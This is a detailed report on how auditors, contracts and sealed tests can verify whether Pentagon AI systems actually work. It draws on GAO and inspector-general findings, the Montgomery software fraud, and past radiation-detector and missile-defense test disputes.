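GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report on AI for weapon systems, says of the Pentagon's efforts to support AI development, such as a shared digital platform and training courses, that "it is too soon to assess effectiveness". This was not a judgement on the AI itself. GAO staff interviewed officials from more than 20 Pentagon organisations and four companies, and reviewed documents. Most of the AI meant for warfighting was still in development, so there was less to evaluate than there is now.

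GAO's other reports from this period also dealt with management. GAO found that the Pentagon's AI strategies did not fully describe resources and risks, according to MeriTalk, and that the department had no overall guidance for buying AI, according to FEDweek. The inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) covered how officials ran the project's contracts.

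In 2024 the DoD Inspector General came closer to examining AI products. Its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* was originally going to cover both the office's policies and the AI products it bought and developed. But the evaluators found that basic policies were overdue and decided to look only at policies. A directive setting out the office's responsibilities, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. The evaluators said they would "consider" evaluating products later. The "effectiveness" in the title therefore refers to how well the office was doing its job, not how well its AI worked.

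The latest of these reports is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. It covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. As of February 2026, the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the same figure. A council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a detailed account of GAO's findings, reports that by April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

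GAO also asked each of the ten components about one AI system or project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results:

| Question about the selected AI use | Replies |
|---|---|
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |

These answers are more useful to a checker than the staffing figures. If nobody monitors a system's outputs, an auditor will have no record of its errors to examine. But a "yes" is weak evidence, because officials were describing their own projects, and monitoring could mean anything from a daily comparison with ground truth to an occasional look at a dashboard. GAO also cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more.

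### Do auditors ever ask whether a system works?

The published reports on the Pentagon's AI described here mostly examine management rather than effectiveness. They may not be typical of all auditors' work, because an audit that measured a secret system's errors would usually be secret too. These reports therefore can't establish that no such audit exists.

Two reviews are partial exceptions. The inspector general's headset audit dealt directly with effectiveness, although the best evidence on performance came from the trial that the testing office reported. GAO has examined one AI tool that the Department of Homeland Security uses to detect personal information as part of its cybersecurity work. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* reports that the department had fully adopted four of 11 recommended practices and partly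 adopted five. The department had not documented where the data used to develop the tool came from or checked whether the data were reliable. GAO's review tells us more about the system than a count of filled posts would, but it checked the conditions for accuracy and did not measure how accurate the tool was.

The clearest counterexample I know of in intelligence doesn't involve modern AI.

In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of the agencies involved to review the President's Surveillance Program, under which the NSA had collected phone and internet data without warrants after the September 11 attacks. Five inspectors general published an unclassified summary in 2009. They found that the program had helped in some counterterrorism investigations but had generally played a limited role in the FBI's work. The CIA's inspector general found that the CIA had no procedures for assessing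 how useful the program's reports were, and that too few working-level staff knew about the program to make full use of it.

This review shows that inspectors general can judge whether a secret intelligence program is useful and can publish at least part of the answer. That may take outside pressure, since Congress had required the review by law and the program was already public and controversial. Even so, the summary came out nearly eight years after the program began. Few military AI systems have had that kind of attention from Congress and the public.

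### Why auditors start with management

The watchdogs have good reasons to examine management. Reporting that an office has filled three of ten posts doesn't help an enemy the way reporting that a detector fails in snow would. Management findings also stay relevant for longer. GAO worked on its October 2026 report for about two years. If it had spent that time measuring one model's accuracy, the military might have replaced the model before anyone read the result.

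Bad management is also a sign that the evidence may be weak. The CIA could not say much about the value of the surveillance program's reports because it had not routinely recorded what they contributed. The Army never set a passing score for its headset, so it could not say whether the headset had passed. A gap like this shows an auditor that officials lack good grounds for their confidence, even if the system later turns out to work.

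The inference is much weaker in the other direction. A program office could fill every post and complete every task in its plan while its detector raised eleven false alarms for every real target. A small, disorganised team could also build an excellent detector. The three filled posts are therefore very weak evidence of whether Maven finds the right targets, and neither its critics nor its supporters should treat them as more than that.

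GAO reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy directs the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect its missions. A committee could ask GAO or the inspector general to find out whether those measurements exist for a particular system, whether anyone set a failing score in advance, who determined the ground truth, and whether the system passed. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the auditors could put the scores in a classified annex and publish most of the other answers.

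Congress, auditors and inspectors general might still find that the Pentagon doesn't have the records. A right to see everything in an agency's files is of little use if the vendor never handed over the test data. Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps respondent told GAO the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and that an Air Force respondent said contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics.

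## Getting performance data from the vendor

A government can buy an AI system and use it in a war without the right to see how the vendor tested it. The vendor may have the only records of the system's errors, and the contract may not require the vendor to share them. Even when officials can test the system themselves, the license may limit whom they can tell about the results.

### What the government gets for its money

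Data rights are the contract terms that determine which of a vendor's software and test data the government may see, use and share. Under the Pentagon's long-standing rules, these rights depend mainly on who paid for development.

| How the software came about | What the government may usually do with it |
|---|---|
| The government paid for all of it | Use it, change it and give it to anyone |
| Both sides paid | Use it and share it for government work, then, usually after five years, do anything with it |
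| The vendor paid for all of it | Use it internally, with tight limits on copying and sharing |
| It is a commercial product | Whatever the vendor's ordinary license allows |

If the government and the vendor both paid to develop the software, officials could give it to an independent laboratory for testing. If it is a commercial product, they might need the vendor's permission. The Pentagon began issuing new versions of these rules in December 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), so a checker should read the contract itself.

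A right to use test data doesn't oblige the vendor to hand it over, so the contract must also list the data as something the vendor has to deliver. Under the traditional rules, it helps to plan for this early. If a contract for custom work names a test as part of the job, the government generally gets unlimited rights in the test data, even if the vendor paid to develop the software.

The Pentagon has bought licenses for the Maven Smart System as a commercial item, Toh and Ayoub report. They object mainly because few commercial products are similar enough to Maven to show whether its price is fair. The choice also affects testing, because it makes Palantir's own license the starting point for negotiations. Officials can ask for more than that license provides, but they may not think to do so.

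Many AI deals are "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts that fall outside the ordinary contracting rules. Congress first authorised them in 1989 to attract universities and companies that didn't usually work for the military. The Pentagon uses them mostly for prototypes. Its spending on these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

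These agreements don't automatically include the standard protections, so officials have to decide which ones to write in. A skilled negotiator could get better access to test data than an ordinary contract would provide, but a hurried one could get none. Vendors also have more freedom to keep the intellectual property in technology the government paid them to develop.

### Subscriptions, resellers and updates

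Most of the AI contracts that GAO examined were for services, and many included software subscriptions. A subscriber may never have a copy of the model. The vendor may run it on its own computers and keep the logs. When the subscription ends, the government may be unable to repeat a test. Subscriptions also have advantages, since the vendor maintains the system and fixes its faults.

Agencies often buy software through a reseller, a company that holds the government contract and supplies other firms' products. The reseller may not have the developer's test records, and the developer may have promised the government nothing beyond its standard license. A similar problem can arise when a product includes another company's software. For example, a promise from Palantir to share Maven's test records would not necessarily cover the Anthropic language model used in Maven.

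Updates make old results less useful. If a vendor changes the model, its instructions or its confidence threshold, the error rates may change even though the product's name and interface stay the same. The new version will often be better overall but could be worse at the one task a unit relies on. Unless the logs record which version was running, nobody can tell afterwards which one made a mistake.

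### What the public can request

The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. From 1974, federal courts generally tested whether information was confidential by asking whether its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store took in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

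A vendor's accuracy figures could easily qualify, since the vendor only has to keep them private and get a promise of confidentiality, which vendors routinely request. But under a 2016 amendment to the law, an agency must also foresee some harm from releasing a record before it withholds it. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. Competitive harm therefore still matters in that court, though the agency doesn't have to show that it would be substantial.

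The exemption covers information that an agency obtained from someone else, so results from a test that the government designed and ran itself are harder to withhold as the vendor's confidential information, although officials may still classify them. The law's exemptions limit only what the public can get and give agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress.

### What buyers have reported

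GAO spent 18 months studying 13 AI acquisitions, four at the Pentagon and nine at three other agencies. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials who managed the purchases. GAO cautions that the 13 cases can't represent all federal AI, but they show in some detail how buyers lose access to evidence.

Maven is one of the 13. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the new capabilities as quickly as possible. The officials found that they couldn't hold vendors to account for the work due each week. They have added performance requirements for the models to later contracts. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting staff, but still wanted more training afterwards.

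Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told GAO about similar problems with two systems. The first used aerial images to assess damage after disasters. FEMA couldn't share the system's outputs with state and federal partners because it hadn't obtained the necessary rights when it signed the contract. Officials also noticed that the model struggled to tell types of dwellings apart, but they never wrote this down. FEMA renewed the contract for another year, and other staff using the system may not have known about the weakness. The second system drafted disaster plans. FEMA used an existing contract for it to save time, then found it couldn't require the vendor to test the product after the award. FEMA had stopped using both systems by February 2026.

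None of the four agencies required its staff to record lessons from AI purchases. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI called for standard contract clauses covering testing, monitoring and data rights. The toolkit meant to contain them was still under development in September 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons, including useful clauses.

In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology companies, began asking vendors to fill in worksheets on matters such as how they evaluated their systems' performance. Its 2022 review, as Toh and Ayoub describe it, found that vendors tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The review, now four years old, shows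 that the Pentagon couldn't have told good products from bad ones by reading the worksheets, but not that the products were bad. The unit removed its guidelines from its website in 2025.

### Four terms to put in the contract

A buyer who wants to verify a vendor's claims needs at least these four promises:

1. Test logs and error cases. For each version it supplies, the vendor delivers the inputs, outputs, confidence scores and correct answers from its tests, including every case the system got wrong.
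2. A sealed test. The government may test any version, before and after buying it, on a sealed test set, meaning cases that the developer has not seen and cannot train on. Government staff run the test, and the vendor may not keep the data.
3. Notice of changes. The vendor gives, say, 30 days' notice before it changes the model, its instructions or its settings. It marks every output with the version that produced it, and keeps the old version running until the government has tested the new one.
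4. Sharing. The government may give the results, and the records behind them, to congressional committees, GAO, inspectors general, the Pentagon's testing office and other agencies considering the product.

If the government buys through a reseller, the reseller should get the same promises in writing from the developer and from the maker of any model inside the product.

Storing test logs is fairly cheap, but reviewing them takes skilled people, who also need clearances if the program is classified. A record of the system's mistakes would be very useful to an enemy. Vendors also worry that a large set of inputs and outputs can help a rival copy their model, and that the errors reveal what data they lack. The government could reduce this risk by reading the records on the vendor's premises, or by naming the few people who may see them.

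A sealed test costs the government more, because analysts have to collect realistic cases and establish the right answer for each. Once a vendor has seen the cases, the government needs new ones. A vendor may reasonably fear that the test will be unfair, which officials can address by giving it practice cases and the scoring rules in advance. It may also reasonably fear that someone will steal the model during the test. Technical methods that test a model without taking it from the vendor can help with that. The White House budget office already tells civilian agencies to test AI on data that the vendor can't access and that closely resembles real use. That guidance exempts national security systems, where a sealed test may matter most.

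Giving notice of changes slows improvements, and running two versions takes extra computing power. A company with thousands of customers won't want to preserve an old model for one of them. The term also conflicts with the Pentagon's policy of adopting leading models within 30 days of release, since the notice period alone could take up all 30 days. A reasonable compromise would let urgent security fixes through at once and require a short, automated retest for everything else. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, already runs leading models through a set of tests over time, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

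The right to share results costs little to exercise, but it may be the right vendors resist most. A bad score could leak or help a rival win the next contract. Some commercial software licenses bar customers from publishing performance tests without the maker's consent. Vendors have a fair case against publication, but a much weaker one against letting cleared auditors read the results under a nondisclosure agreement.

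All four terms are harder for small firms to meet. If keeping the records and supporting the tests cost $200,000 a year, that would be 20 percent of a $1 million contract but only 0.2 percent of a $100 million one. A small firm may also have only one product, so a single leaked error rate could ruin it. If the government made vendors cover these costs themselves, it could end up buying from only a few very large firms. It would do better to pay for testing separately and to require less of small trials than of systems that choose targets. Maven officials told GAO that they gave several AI vendors relatively small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases.

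That is also when a buyer has the most bargaining power. Proposals to supply the Army with targeting software for a new combat vehicle included license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army refused and looked for something cheaper. Doing so would have been much harder if the vehicles had already depended on the software.

### The man who found codes in Al Jazeera

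The case of Dennis Montgomery shows what can happen when a buyer has none of these rights. Montgomery had a two-year degree in medical technology and called himself an inventor. In 1998 he helped found a Nevada company, eTreppid Technologies, with the investor Warren Trepp. He failed to sell his video software to Hollywood for colorising old films or to casinos for catching cheats. After the September 11 attacks he found buyers in Washington. *Dubious Deal, Cloaked by National Security Claim* (Lichtblau and Risen, 2011) reports that Special Operations Command and the Air Force gave eTreppid almost $10 million in contracts. Both wanted software that could pick out people and other targets in drone video, much as Maven's vision models do now.

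In 2003 Montgomery told the CIA that his software had found hidden letters and numbers in Al Jazeera's television broadcasts. Some looked like map coordinates and others like flight numbers, such as "AF" followed by digits. The CIA concluded that al Qaeda was sending its agents a list of targets. The supposed targets included the White House, Seattle's Space Needle and Tappahannock, a Virginia town of 2,000 people, as Younge recounts in *CIA blunder on al-Jazeera terror messages*.

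That December the government raised its terror alert to orange. President Bush ordered flights from France, Britain and Mexico to stay on the ground or turn back. Airlines canceled about 30. Officials at one White House meeting discussed shooting down airliners, according to a former official who was there. Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary, later acknowledged there had been no secret messages, but said the analysis was only one reason for the alert.

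Very few people knew where the information had come from. According to a Playboy account quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Bush Admin Raised Terror Alert*, one CIA officer who did know asked for the algorithms, and Montgomery's side refused. Frances Townsend, then a White House adviser, told the magazine that officials had relied on technical people to say whether the idea was feasible.

French officials wanted to know why the United States kept stopping their planes, and the CIA eventually told them. A French technology firm then studied the broadcasts and found that the pictures had too few pixels to hold the hidden codes, according to James Risen's book *Pay Any Price*, as summarised in *Montgomery v. Risen* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016). Accounts differ on whether the firm ever had Montgomery's software, but it didn't need the software to reach that conclusion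 because the broadcasts were public.

Trepp later told the FBI about another demonstration, in which Montgomery stood in a field with a toy bazooka while visiting military officers watched a screen indoors. The software appeared to recognise the weapon, but Trepp said Montgomery had used a hidden phone to signal an employee, who pressed a key that put the image on the screen. Montgomery denies rigging any tests and says an Air Force report verified them. He has not faced charges over the contracts.

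### How secrecy kept the sales going

The CIA stopped believing in the software soon after the alarm but apparently didn't tell Special Operations Command. NBC News revealed the episode in June 2005, in Myers and Roston's *Bogus analysis led to terror alert in Dec. 2003*, without naming Montgomery. In 2006 his co-workers told the FBI that he had faked tests. Even so, the Air Force agreed to a $3 million deal with his next company in January 2009. Its contracting officer knew other agencies had doubts and wrote in an email that if they examined the deal, "we are all toast". The Air Force appears to have used the software to look for Somali plotters at President Obama's inauguration, but there was no plot. The Air Force canceled the contract that May, having paid about $2.5 million, according to Aram Roston in Democracy Now!'s *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon* (2009).

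When Montgomery and Trepp sued each other, the Justice Department told the courts that details of the government's dealings with Montgomery were state secrets. Government staff spent three days removing references to the technology from the home computers of Montgomery's former lawyer. The secrecy hid the evidence that officials had bought something that didn't work, though it may also have protected real secrets, such as what the CIA was looking for. By 2011 Montgomery and his associates had received more than $20 million in contracts, and the government had not tried to recover any of it.

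Montgomery also kept the software itself from the courts. In the Nevada lawsuit, a judge ordered him to produce it and fined him $2,500 for each day he didn't. He settled without producing it. In 2015 he sued Risen for defamation and again refused to hand over the software, citing confidentiality and intellectual property. He then said he had given his only copy to the FBI, and later swore that he didn't believe he had ever had access to it.

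Two federal courts ruled against Montgomery. In its 2017 opinion, published as FindLaw's *Montgomery v. Risen*, the appeals court described "software that could never be verified" and doubted that it was classified, since the government had left it out of its request for secrecy in Nevada. Montgomery lost because he offered virtually no evidence that the software worked, so neither court needed to decide whether it was a fake. He still maintains that it worked, and in 2022 he asked the Nevada court to restrict the government's use of the state secrets privilege, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Montgomery et al v. eTreppid Technologies et al* (2022).

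### The check that would have caught it first

A sealed test before the first military contract would probably have exposed the software earliest. Officials could have chosen their own video, with weapons in some clips and not in others, and run the software on a government computer with nobody from eTreppid in the building, so an employee with a phone couldn't have helped. If Montgomery had refused such a test, the government could have declined to pay him.

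The CIA officer who asked Montgomery for his algorithms was right to be suspicious, but Montgomery could call them a trade secret, as honest inventors also do. A sealed test removes that excuse because the vendor doesn't have to explain anything. For the Al Jazeera claim, officials could have mixed the network's broadcasts with those of other channels, removed the labels and included some clips twice. A real decoder should have found the same codes in both copies of a clip and none in an unrelated cooking program.

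The French firm's approach took even less work, and the CIA could have tried it before the government canceled any flights. Waiting to see whether the predictions came true would not have worked as well, because once the flights were canceled, the lack of a hijacking could mean either that the codes were false or that the warning had prevented one.

The right to share results would have helped later. By early 2004 American officials had the French finding. If the CIA had passed it to every agency buying from Montgomery, the Air Force would have had to explain why, five years later, it was paying for the same software.

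## Judging whether the tests were fair

Officers saw Dennis Montgomery's software succeed in demonstrations, but his own company ran them. Even an honest vendor can produce a misleading score by practising on the test cases or by leaving out bad trials for what seems a good reason. So a checker who has the test records still has to decide how far to trust the score.

### What to ask about a test

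An auditor can work through six questions, roughly in this order:

1. Who chose the cases? A vendor or program office may pick ones the system handles well, perhaps without meaning to.
2. Had the developer seen them? A model can learn the particular cases it will face and still fail on new ones.
3. Did the conditions match real use? The auditor checks the test against the conditions that the claim specifies.
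4. Who set the ground truth? Analysts who label images after a test can be wrong, and if they have already seen the system's answers they may drift towards agreeing with them.
5. Which trials did the testers drop? Equipment breaks down in every test, and some trials deserve exclusion. The auditor needs a list of every trial the testers started, with the reason for each exclusion, and should check that they set the rule for exclusions before they saw the results.
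6. Was the human operator part of the test? If soldiers will use the system, the test should measure what ordinary soldiers achieve with it, without the vendor's engineers at their side.

If the test compared a new system with an old one, the auditor should also ask whether the old one had its usual operators and procedures.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), written by the Pentagon's testing office, covers most of this list. It governs operational tests of systems that contain AI. Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers. The testers withhold a fourth set, the sealed test set, from the developers. It must not overlap with the others, and it must represent real operations and include inputs unlike the training data. Testers must also find out whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it goes wrong. The manual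 applies to special access programs too, so secrecy does not exempt a program from using a sealed test set.

It is less clear how closely programs follow such rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers GAO's October report, which surveyed projects that included target recognition. Officials acknowledged that the department's AI projects don't always follow its AI guidelines closely. Those guidelines are separate from the testing manual, so this is only indirect evidence about tests.

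### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system succeeds in every trial. If its true success rate is R and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times. A system that works 90 percent of the time has slightly less than a 10 percent chance of succeeding 22 times in a row. A tester who sees 22 straight successes can therefore claim 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. "Confidence" here means that a system below the required reliability would pass such a test at most one time in ten. As a formula:

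n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(reliability)

| Reliability to show | Confidence | Straight successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 11 |
| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

Ten successes in ten tests show, with 90 percent confidence, only that the system works at least 79 percent of the time.

A test can continue after a failure, but it then needs more trials. To show 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence, testers need 38 trials if one fails and 52 if two fail. Vendors can fairly object that the shortest test, 22 trials with no failures, rejects many good systems. A system that works 95 percent of the time would pass it only about one time in three. A vendor who believes in its product should therefore want a longer test that allows some failures.

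The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector flags fewer than one in 1,000 harmless vehicles, testers must run it on 2,995 harmless vehicles without a single alarm. False alarms matter so much when targets are rare that a test with hundreds of launchers and a few dozen ordinary trucks leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know.

All of these numbers assume that the trials are independent, and trials that resemble one another count for less. Suppose testers show a detector 300 images of launchers and it recognises every one. That would seem to show 99 percent reliability. But suppose the testers took ten images each of 30 parked launchers. If the software recognises a launcher in the first image, it will probably recognise it in the next nine. Statisticians correct for this, roughly, by dividing the number of images by

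1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of images per launcher and ρ is the correlation between results for the same launcher. With ten images per launcher and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 images are worth about 55 independent ones. The detector's perfect score then shows about 95 percent reliability. If the images of each launcher were nearly identical, the 300 would be worth only 30, and the score would show about 90 percent. When every trial succeeds, nobody can estimate the correlation from the results, so a cautious auditor counts launchers instead of images.

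More trials also can't make up for missing conditions. A detector that succeeds 299 times in the desert might still fail in snow.

### The radiation detectors

American ports pass cargo through monitors that detect radiation but can't tell ceramic tile, which is harmlessly radioactive, from the highly enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security wanted to spend up to $1.2 billion on new monitors that could tell them apart. Congress required the secretary to first certify that the new monitors would bring "a significant increase in operational effectiveness". The department's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office ran the main tests in Nevada that February and March, comparing three vendors' new monitors with existing equipment.

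*Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (Aloise and Rhodes, 2007), GAO's testimony to Congress, reported that before the formal tests, the office held "dry runs" and "dress rehearsals" in which vendors collected readings from the test materials and adjusted their software. Almost all of the materials in the formal tests, and most of the combinations, were identical to those in the rehearsals. Rehearsals are useful for finding broken equipment and mistakes in data collection, but the office could have rehearsed with one set of materials and tested with another.

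The tests were also too easy. A smuggler can hide nuclear material in cargo that gives off harmless radiation of its own. In November 2006, experts from the Energy Department's laboratories warned that the office's masking materials were too weak to hide anything. The office replied that it couldn't get stronger ones before the secretary's June deadline, and that its materials matched the average emissions of cargo at a New York container terminal. That average is a poor standard for catching smugglers, because they can choose their cargo, though it would be a sensible one for estimating delays to ordinary trade.

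The testers also compared the new monitors with a weaker version of the existing system. When a customs officer's handheld detector gives an unclear reading, the officer is supposed to send the data to the customs agency's scientists for advice, but the testers left out this step.

The main tests had enough runs, since the National Institute of Standards and Technology had worked out how many they needed. The office also ran "blind" tests on 12 other combinations of materials, without asking the institute how many runs to do. Some of the nuclear materials in these tests were ones the vendors used every day to calibrate their monitors. Even if the monitors had identified all 12 combinations, and each counted as one independent trial, the blind tests would have shown only about 83 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence.

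GAO concluded that the Nevada tests could not support a decision to buy the monitors. The tests' stated purpose was to establish operational effectiveness, but GAO described them as a developmental demonstration under controlled conditions. A later review team discounted GAO's finding of bias, according to American City & County's *Report Finds Inconclusive Answers To Radiation Detector Test*. But regardless of intent, a score on rehearsed materials can't show how well the monitors would identify new ones.

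GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008) found that the department's report on another phase of testing did not fully disclose the limits of its results. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) found that the department had improved its tests, and that preliminary results showed the limits of the new technology.

### The warhead and the decoys

A missile-defense interceptor may have to pick a warhead out of a group of decoys. In June 1997, in a test called IFT-1A, the Pentagon sent a Boeing infrared sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and eight decoys. After the flight, software from the contractor TRW compared each object's infrared signal with the signal predicted for each type of object, then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. That August, Boeing and TRW reported that the software had picked out the warhead and that the sensor's performance was "excellent".

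GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a review for Representative Edward Markey, found that TRW's result was based on about a third of the signals from the flight. The contractors first reported this in writing in April 1998, though Pentagon officials recalled hearing about it in August 1997. TRW had also trimmed the software's reference data to match the shorter stretch of flight, which was reasonable because the software compares each signal with the one it expects at that moment.

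The contractors had reasons for leaving out the rest. Early in the flight, the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and the sensor was losing signals, which would have made the software stop tracking the objects and start again. Boeing said the images blurred near the end because the sensor was flying past the objects, while a real interceptor would fly towards them. An outside team also said the final seconds were missing because objects had begun to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that the contractors had cut several seconds from before that point.

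When they later added back a few seconds of data near the end, the software still ranked the warhead first, but one decoy was rising in the ranking. GAO could not determine whether more of the missing data was usable or whether another object would have overtaken the warhead. TRW said it had also run the software on a fuller set of signals and got the same result, but GAO found no such analysis in the August report.

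By then the software was the subject of a lawsuit. In February 1996 Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer at TRW, told the company that a planned addition to the software could not extract the features it needed to identify objects. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. She later added the allegation that TRW had misrepresented the flight test.

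GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a companion review for Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Howard Berman, describes how two groups examined the software during the government's investigation of her claims. One of them, Nichols Research, a contractor that advised the program office, used simulated objects instead of the flight data and gave the software "perfect knowledge" of the features those objects would display. The software met Boeing's requirements in nearly every case, but an enemy is unlikely to provide that knowledge.

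The second group, scientists from federally funded research centers, did use it and got essentially the same results as TRW. But they worked with the same third of the signals, which Boeing and TRW had already processed, and with reference data from TRW's simulations. They checked TRW's calculations but not its choice of data. One member told GAO that this was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw data. GAO concluded that neither group had definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim.

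The Justice Department decided in 1999 not to join the lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reports that GAO found no fraud and judged that the contractors' reports, taken together, had conveyed the test's limitations. GAO objected to vague praise such as "excellent", but Boeing defended the word, saying the sensor had produced useful data even though its detectors ran 20 to 30 percent hotter than planned. The Pentagon and the contractors called GAO's report irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen a different design.

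Program officials also pointed out that the flight was an early experiment, never meant to prove that the sensor met its requirements. This is a good defense of the flight, but a weaker defense of the claim that the software could tell warheads from decoys. Someone who hears such a claim should ask for the result on all the data, then the result after exclusions, and the reason for each exclusion.

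The next tests were simpler. The Pentagon had planned to use all nine objects in its first two attempts to hit a mock warhead, but it used only the warhead and one large balloon in those attempts and in the third. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, alleged that the program was hiding the sensor's weakness. Officials said they were following an independent panel's advice to show that an interceptor could hit a simple target before adding decoys. That is a sensible way to develop a weapon, but a hit in such a test is poor evidence that the interceptor can deal with realistic decoys.

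### Right 25 percent of the time, confident 90 percent

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program had performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but gave its answers 90 percent confidence. Simpson blamed the training data.

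The figure is a general's spoken estimate, given without the number of trials or a definition of "right". The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, so the case doesn't show what a change of angle alone can do, though people often cite it for that. To separate the causes, testers would have to vary one thing at a time or try every combination. Two sensors, two angles and one or several missiles make eight combinations. Showing 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence would take 22 straight successes in each, or 176 in total. Test designers can often use fewer trials by assuming that some effects carry over from one combination to another, but an auditor should ask what they assumed.

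The program's confidence is more worrying, because an analyst with little time might check only the answers it marks as doubtful, and here it would have marked few of its errors. A fair test should therefore record the program's stated confidence in each answer and check how often answers at each confidence level were right. If answers marked "90 percent" are right a quarter of the time, users should ignore the marks.

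### What AI changes

Testers can usually assume that a missile from next year's production line will behave much like the one they tested this year. But AI models change whenever developers retrain them, and the Department of Defense manual warns that even the same training data can produce different models on different runs. The manual requires program managers to decide what will trigger a new test, and testers to watch for changes in the data the system receives.

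One way to retest that takes little effort is to run the old and new versions on the same sealed cases and look at where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on ten cases out of 1,000, and the new version is wrong on eight of those. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would be wrong on eight or more of the ten about 5 percent of the time. That is worrying but not conclusive, so the sealed set needs many examples of whatever the unit cares about most. The set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if the vendor never sees the cases, because the vendor can use each score it learns to adjust the model.

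Language models are harder to test because many of their tasks have no single right answer. A staff officer might accept several different plans for the same strike, whereas an image either contains a launcher or doesn't. In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools wrote ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The AI wrote plans about 400 times faster, but the time it takes to get a plan that works is a more useful measure. If a planner needs five minutes to check each AI plan, checking all ten takes 50 minutes.

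In a fairer test, experienced planners would grade the human and AI plans without knowing which were which. They would agree beforehand on what makes a plan fail, such as too little fuel or the wrong weapon for a target. Testers should also repeat and reword each request, because a language model may give a good plan the first time and a bad one the second.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for testing these systems as "still emerging". The testing office's manual leaves generative AI, which includes language models, for a later update, once test procedures have matured.

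There are also more models to test. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. If each company released four new models a year, testers would have to examine 32, or more than one every two weeks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by the following month. Any score for the Maven Smart System that depended on Claude would no longer apply after that move.

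### Thirty days

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, published its AI strategy in January as a memorandum from Hegseth. He ordered the chief AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The order doesn't oblige anyone to field every new model, but Hegseth also made the ability to deploy that quickly a "primary procurement criterion". He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

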